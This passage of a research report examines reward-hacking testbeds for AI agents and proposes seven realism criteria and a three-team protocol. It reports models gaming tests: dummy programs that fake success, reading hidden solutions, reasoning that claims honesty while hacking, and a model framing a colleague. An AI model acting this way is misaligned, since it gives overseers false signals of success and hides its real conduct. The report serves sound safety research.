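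Golechha and colleagues also trained models with KL penalties of different strengths. They described some possible hacks in the prompt and asked the models not to use them, but all four models learned to hack under most settings. With a penalty, models sometimes hacked the tests while their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A remedy that worked in the traffic simulator might therefore hide reward hacking in a language model instead of preventing it.

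### Whether testbed errors differ from real ones

Some testbed proxies, such as the one that rewards saving insulin at the expense of health, are clearly not what a practitioner would choose. But others reproduce common mistakes, and recent evidence from training makes planted loopholes look more realistic.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run that used many collections of tasks, some of them public. The developers checked the tasks before training, but still merged 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run. One public collection revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback to the agent. Another left the correct solution in the project's history, and a third left reference solutions in a branch of the code that the agent could open. The last closely resembles the solution files that researchers deliberately hid in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. Some fixes addressed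 problems other than loopholes, such as tasks in other collections that had empty instructions or missing programs.

Artificial testbeds can also contain genuine mistakes. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov built coding tasks with varied tests so that no single hack would work on all of them. Two models found one anyway by replacing basic programs on the computer, such as the one that runs commands, with dummies that always report success. Yudelson and Ivanov write that they had thought no universal hack existed, so they had missed a causal pathway in an environment they designed to be hackable.

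Planted leaks therefore resemble real ones in kind, at least for coding agents, but they may differ in how easy they are to find and how long they last. Avalon-M1's developers repaired loopholes as they found them, so their agents faced a changing set of flaws, while most testbeds keep the same flaws throughout.

### Evidence of transfer

If artificial errors are good stand-ins for real ones, results from testbeds should predict results from realistic training, and different testbeds should rank models similarly. There is little direct evidence on the first prediction, and most of the evidence on the second goes against it.

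Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the two models that hacked least in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' eight settings, but Gabor and colleagues found it was a clear outlier for how much it hacked on unambiguous problems in *EvilGenie*. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compared many evaluations across models. Evaluations of the same trait often correlated strongly, but *EvilGenie* and School of Reward Hacks, which both test for reward hacking, did not correlate strongly with each other.

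Even within one testbed, how models rank by hack rate can depend on the type of hack. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest hack rate of 12 models for bugs in the rules (8 percent) and the highest for editing what an opponent sees (31.4 percent). The published rates for hidden solution files and for rule bugs have a rank correlation of about 0.08, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of this difference is due to chance, because each rate for rule bugs comes from only about 25 runs.

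When two testbeds disagree, neither is necessarily wrong. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* points out that it measures cheating when an honest solution exists, while ImpossibleBench measures cheating when none does, and a model could easily do one without the other. Small differences in prompts can also change a ranking. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its rankings of three models with published ones. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four that required free-form answers to match a label exactly, probably because the prompts differed. If rankings change this easily, a good result in one testbed is weak evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere.

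The tendency to hack carries over more reliably than the rankings do. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in a minimal testbed and found that they also hacked on two standard sets of programming problems, though less often on the harder one. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on written examples of harmless hacks. The models then hacked in new ways and sometimes became misaligned more broadly. Taylor and colleagues say researchers still need to confirm this with more realistic tasks and training. Both studies used artificial hacking in training and testing, so they show transfer between testbeds but not to real systems.

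Attempts to reproduce Anthropic's production-training result are closer to a comparison with realistic training. Golechha and colleagues used open models and competitive programming problems that they had made vulnerable to three hacks. In one version, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing the hacks. The models learned to hack in most experiments, as Anthropic's model had, but broader misconduct was inconsistent. One model framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials but misbehaved in only 2.5 to 5.5 percent of trials on three other tests.

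Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models on more varied coding tasks, without telling them about any hacks beforehand. The models hacked more often in several unfamiliar environments, including ImpossibleBench and a chess test, but showed almost no broader misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a model trained on varied tasks may learn a collection of separate tricks, while one trained on a few hacks that always work may learn to see itself as a cheat. They admit that they formed this explanation partly after seeing the results.

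Results don't simply get closer to Anthropic's findings as environments become more realistic. Yudelson and Ivanov consider their tasks more diverse than Golechha and colleagues' but probably less realistic than Anthropic's, and they saw less misconduct than either of the other studies. The three studies also used different models, training methods and ways of introducing the hacks, so nobody can yet say how much task realism contributed.

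Liu and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison because they tested the same methods on real and planted loopholes. In addition to using the 32 historical regulations, they wrote 20 with planted loopholes and moved each of those 20 into a fictional world. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each of three methods found.

| Method | Historical | Invented | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
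| Sampling many answers from the untrained model | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Evolving better prompts | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Reinforcement learning was the best of the three methods on the historical regulations but the worst on the fictional ones. A researcher with only the fictional regulations would have concluded that training doesn't help a model find loopholes. Liu and colleagues explain that the historical regulations have several interacting weaknesses, so a model that keeps adapting after one loophole closes can find more. The fictional regulations mostly contain loopholes that the researchers planted, so progress stops sooner.

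Liu and colleagues also trained a model only on the historical regulations and tested it on the planted ones. The best of several saved versions of this model found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than a model trained on the planted regulations. This is promising evidence for realistic training tasks, though choosing the best version makes the comparison generous. All the regulations run in a simulator, and Liu and colleagues caution that their results support a mechanism but don't measure how much economic harm it would do in reality. The transfer also runs from real loopholes to planted ones, whereas using a testbed to predict a real system relies on transfer in the opposite direction.

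## Criteria for a realistic misspecification testbed

Researchers need a way to judge a testbed before they use its results to predict how real systems will hack their rewards. The seven criteria below are this report's own synthesis. Several overlap with published benchmark standards, but none of the standards discussed here contains all seven.

### What existing standards cover

Most existing standards concern benchmarks that measure what AI systems can do. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for them. A benchmark has task validity when an agent can solve its tasks if and only if the agent has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity when passing the check means that the agent succeeded.

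Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. One of them, τ-bench, tests customer-service agents and includes some deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned only empty replies passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o did. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), researchers also found and corrected dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench.

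In a testbed for reward hacking, the hidden measure of the true reward should meet this checklist. The proxy needs to lack outcome validity, and it should fall short in the way a real designer's proxy would.

Many benchmarks also have a weak connection to the real world. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4 percent of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

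Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, applied similar standards to 19 safety studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They found that none had high external validity, the degree to which findings hold outside the experiment. They rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible" (a measure of evidence quality, not probability), partly because neither of the two relevant studies had confirmed the behaviour under natural conditions. Developers have since reported reward hacking in their own training runs, so this objection is out of date, but many testbeds are still artificial.

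Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until the end of March 2026. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a more relevant post on NIST's research blog, Hamin and Edelman argue that tasks and scoring must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming.

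### Seven criteria

**1. Someone chose the proxy in good faith.** The designer was trying to capture the goal and did not know how the proxy would fail. Researchers who choose a flaw deliberately are likely to pick one that is easy to describe and detect, which may not be the kind designers miss. Checking this criterion requires finding out who chose the proxy and what they knew at the time, preferably from a dated document. Researchers who meet the criterion can't decide which failure to study, and some of their proxies may not fail at all.

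**2. The proxy tracks the true reward in ordinary behaviour.** Nobody would choose a proxy that plainly failed to do this, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Before training, researchers can calculate Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation r from a sample of the base policy's behaviour and check that it is reliably above zero. This requires measuring the true reward for every case in the sample, which is expensive if people have to judge each one. Researchers should also report how varied the sample was, since r can change greatly with the range of behaviour.

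**3. The designer recorded a causal account before training.** The account lists the routes by which the designer expected the system's actions to affect the proxy and the goal, and any risks the designer noticed and accepted. Without it, nobody can reliably tell a causal pathway the designer missed from a risk they knew about. Knox and colleagues already advise researchers to publish why they chose a reward function, but this criterion also requires the account to predate the first training run. Writing it takes little time, but a designer who has to draw every route may notice one they would otherwise have missed, which would make the proxy better than usual.

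**4. An honest agent can succeed.** If honest work can't earn the full reward, the testbed measures only what agents do when they have no better option. The two programming environments in *SimHack* meet this criterion. They give 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 points for code that either solves the problem or passes a weak check, so an honest solution earns as much as a hack.

Zhu and colleagues recommend supplying an automatic solver to show that a task is possible, but one solution may not be enough. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) used a single reference solution to check that repaired verifiers still accepted honest work. The check didn't detect that some repairs blocked a legitimate programming tool, because the reference solution didn't use that tool. Filtering tasks with a solver can also make a testbed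 too easy. Zhong and colleagues excluded any task that their solver failed four times, and agents tend to hack less on easy tasks.

**5. A separate measure of the true reward withstands optimisation.** Otherwise, researchers can't distinguish a better agent from one that has gamed both the proxy and the separate measure. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a setup in which one agent does the work, a second scores it on hidden data with a standard program, and a third inspects the record for signs of gaming. The researchers checked the third agent's verdicts against human judgement.

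Researchers can also strengthen the hidden measure by attacking it. In Zhong and colleagues' method, one language-model agent tries to pass a verifier without doing the task, a second repairs the verifier, and a third checks that honest solutions still pass. The agents repeat this until the attacks fail, for up to ten rounds. The researchers used a weaker model to make the repairs and a stronger one to test them. The stronger model's attack success rate fell from 76 to 0 percent on KernelBench, a set of chip-programming tasks that share one verifier. It fell only from 39 to 17 percent on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, each with its own tests. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) also tests repaired verifiers against stronger agents.

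In a testbed, researchers would repair only the hidden measure and leave the proxy as its designer wrote it. If the tasks are varied, some attacks on the hidden measure will probably still succeed.

**6. Researchers report the proxies that agents did not hack, and do not tune their settings to produce hacking.** A collection that includes only successful demonstrations makes hacking look more common than it is. Uuk and colleagues warn that the studies they reviewed probably over-represent striking positive findings. They also ask whether an experimenter's choices, such as the wording of a prompt, could have influenced a result. To meet this criterion, researchers can publish their proxies and training settings before the first run and then report every outcome. They will pay for many runs that show no hacking, and their paper will probably be less dramatic.

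**7. The mix of failures matches a named population.** A detector that works on one kind of error may fail on another, so its average score depends on which kinds the testbed contains. Researchers should say which real systems the testbed represents and draw its proxies at random from those systems. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1 percent of benchmarks used any random sampling.

Researchers then need a way to compare the two mixes. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, though they acknowledge the boundary is fuzzy. The distinction is useful because a flawed reward usually needs a new scoring rule, while a loosely constrained environment needs a bug fix or a new restriction. This criterion probably takes the most work of the seven, because researchers must first survey failures in the real population.

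### How six testbeds score

The table applies the criteria to six testbeds. "Part" means that a testbed meets some of a criterion, or probably meets it but its researchers did not check.

| Testbed | Good faith | Tracks goal | Causal account | Honest route | True reward | Full reporting | Failure mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' nine proxies | Part | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
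| Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin proxy | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* | No | Part | No | Yes | Part | Yes | No |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Part | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Part | No |
| *Terminal Wrench* | Yes | Part | No | Yes | Part | Part | Part |
| Liu and colleagues' historical regulations | Part | Part | No | Part | Part | Part | No |

Some of these scores are debatable. Pan and colleagues get full marks for reporting because they included the four proxies that did not lower the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues fail the same criterion because they tuned their settings to produce hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gets a "Part" because it gives results for all 13 models, including two with no recorded cheating on the standard tasks, but its main tasks were designed to bring out reward hacking under pressure.

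The historical regulations are the hardest to assess. Real institutions wrote the rules in good faith, but Liu and colleagues wrote the scoring system, which in the airline example gives a traveller one point for every dollar saved. The researchers also give a larger reward to any strategy that beats the best score so far. Once a loophole has set the record, an honest strategy may no longer be able to earn the larger reward.

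None of the six testbeds has a causal account that predates training, so researchers can use them to study what agents do with a flawed proxy, but not to establish whether the proxy's designer missed a pathway.

### Certain detection or a real mistake

The table also shows a conflict between good faith and reliable detection. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* automatically detects every use of its planted files, and all 2,225 runs cost about $2,500, but its researchers chose the flaw themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* acknowledges that its method assumes the original task has no flaws, so it doesn't suit complex environments that already contain bugs.

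*Terminal Wrench* has the opposite problem. Its verifiers contain unintentional mistakes, but someone has to decide whether each run was a hack. In one experiment, a language model rated how suspicious the runs looked. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest runs, it caught 82 percent of the hacks when it was given the agent's reasoning, but only 44 percent without the agent's reasoning and comments.

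*Reward Hacking Benchmark* falls between the two. Its researchers placed the tempting files themselves but tried to copy common practice. Fixed rules flag suspicious actions in the logs, and a manual check confirmed hacks in 47 of 50 flagged runs and found none in 50 unflagged runs.

Restoring an old mistake partly avoids the conflict. Someone made the mistake in good faith and someone else later fixed it, so researchers can undo the fix and know exactly what to look for. Liu and colleagues did this with their historical regulations, using the real amendments as the answer key.

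The same approach could work for coding tasks. Terminal-Bench's maintainers revised 28 of its 89 tasks after users reviewed the benchmark. If any of those revisions closed a loophole, the old tests could serve as the proxy and the new tests as a better measure of the true reward. A run that passes the old tests but fails the new ones would probably be a hack. Zhong and colleagues' original and repaired verifiers could be paired in the same way.

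However, only mistakes that somebody noticed can be restored. Liu and colleagues similarly note that their amendments don't cover every possible loophole. The fixes are also often public, so a model may have read about them in training.

### A protocol with three teams

Researchers can meet most of the criteria by dividing the work among three teams. For example, they might build an environment in which an AI agent answers customers' requests for an online shop. The numbers in this example are invented.

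**The first team defines the goal and a hidden measure.** *Position* (2025) borrows a social science framework that separates a broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting measurements. Here the broad concept is good customer support. The team defines a request as solved if the customer receives what the shop's rules allow and doesn't need to ask again within 14 days. Its instrument is a program that checks the shop's database and the customer's later messages.

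The team also includes requests the agent should refuse, such as a refund for a non-refundable item. The agent must find the right rule and explain it, so it can't succeed by doing nothing, the way the empty agent did in τ-bench. Other agents then try to fool the hidden measure, and the team fixes any weaknesses this exposes.

**The second team chooses the proxy.** Its three members run support desks. They receive the goal, a description of the ticket software and 1,000 past tickets that human staff handled, but they don't see the hidden measure. Their proxy gives the agent 1 point for closing a ticket and takes the point away if the customer reopens it within seven days.

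They also draw their causal graph, which is

helpful reply → problem solved → ticket stays closed.

The researchers note one risk beside the graph: the agent might close tickets too early. They accept this risk because they expect most dissatisfied customers to reopen their tickets. They then seal the graph and the note.

The researchers then check how well the proxy tracks the goal in the past tickets. Staff solved 800 of the 1,000 requests, and 760 of those tickets stayed closed. Of the 200 unsolved requests, 60 tickets also stayed closed and 140 did not. The correlation between the two measures is

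r = (760 × 140 − 40 × 60) / √(800 × 200 × 820 × 180) ≈ 0.68.

By this standard, the proxy is a reasonable choice.

The researchers train the agent with settings they fixed in advance, then test it on 1,000 new tickets. After training, 950 tickets stay closed, up from 820, but the agent solves only 620 requests, down from 800. In 350 cases, it earns a point without solving the request.

**The third team classifies the failures.** It receives the records of these 350 tickets, mixed with the same number of honest successes. Without seeing the second team's graph, its members describe how the agent earned each point. The researchers then open the sealed record and compare it with these descriptions.

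| What happened | Tickets | In the sealed record? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent told customers to open a new ticket for any further question | 180 | No | Missed pathway |
| The agent closed the ticket early and the customer gave up | 90 | Yes, as an accepted risk | Known risk |
| The agent sent a type of attachment that disabled the reopen button | 50 | No | Missed pathway through a bug, listed separately |
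| Reviewers could not agree | 30 | Not applicable | Undetermined |

The first row passes all three tests for a missed causal pathway. The reviewers can name the pathway, the designers' record doesn't contain it, and a heavier penalty for reopened tickets wouldn't help, because these customers open new tickets instead.

The 180 tickets still count as one missed pathway because they all have the same cause. This environment therefore provides one missed pathway, one known risk and one exploitable bug. Researchers would need many environments with different designers to estimate how common each cause is.

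Some disagreement among the reviewers is normal. In Liu and colleagues' study, two people judged whether a model's strategy used the same loophole that an amendment had closed. They agreed on 83 percent of pairs, and a third person settled the rest. The third team could settle its disagreements the same way, but it should report how often they occurred.

### Objections to the protocol

The most obvious objection is that this is slow. If three teams of three people each work for five days, one environment takes 45 person-days. Suppose each environment produces one failure with a clear cause, and about half of all failures are missed pathways. Researchers would need about 25 environments, or 1,125 person-days, to estimate that share to within 20 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would take about 100 environments.

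Building every testbed this way would be wasteful. A small reference set would be enough to check whether cheaper testbeds with planted loopholes rank models and remedies in the same order. If they do, researchers can use the cheaper ones for most purposes. Labs could also ask their training-task vendors to write a short causal account before delivery. This would cost much less than a separate study, and the accounts would come from people doing their normal work.

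Another objection is that practitioners may behave differently in a study than at work. They have less at stake and less time, and they may be unusually careful if they know the study is about reward hacking. The researchers could present the study as one about reward design and explain its full purpose afterwards. They could also pay participants according to how well the agent serves customers.

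A more serious difference is that real designers usually watch trial runs and change the reward when something looks wrong. The second team should be allowed to do this too, as long as it updates its causal account before each new run and the researchers keep every version. The remaining failures would then be ones that ordinary checking had missed.

Drawing the graph may change how people design a reward. Researchers could measure this by having all the practitioners choose a proxy, but asking a randomly selected half to draw a graph as well. If agents hack that half's proxies less often, drawing the graph improves the designs, and the protocol will underestimate how often designers miss pathways.

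The last objection is that published environments end up in training data. A model trained on them might learn a loophole, which would raise its hacking rate, or learn to recognise them as tests, which would probably lower it. Because the effect could go either way, researchers couldn't correct for it just by knowing that the model had seen the environments.

Bean and colleagues recommend testing for such leaks and keeping some tasks private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* publishes its tasks but requires an access agreement for parts of the grader.

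Outsiders can't judge whether a secret proxy is realistic, so researchers could publish the protocol and all retired environments, and let a few independent reviewers inspect the current ones. When an environment leaks, a new group of practitioners can choose a new proxy for the same goal. If the first team's hidden measure has stayed private, it can be reused, so the replacement would take less than the original 45 person-days.
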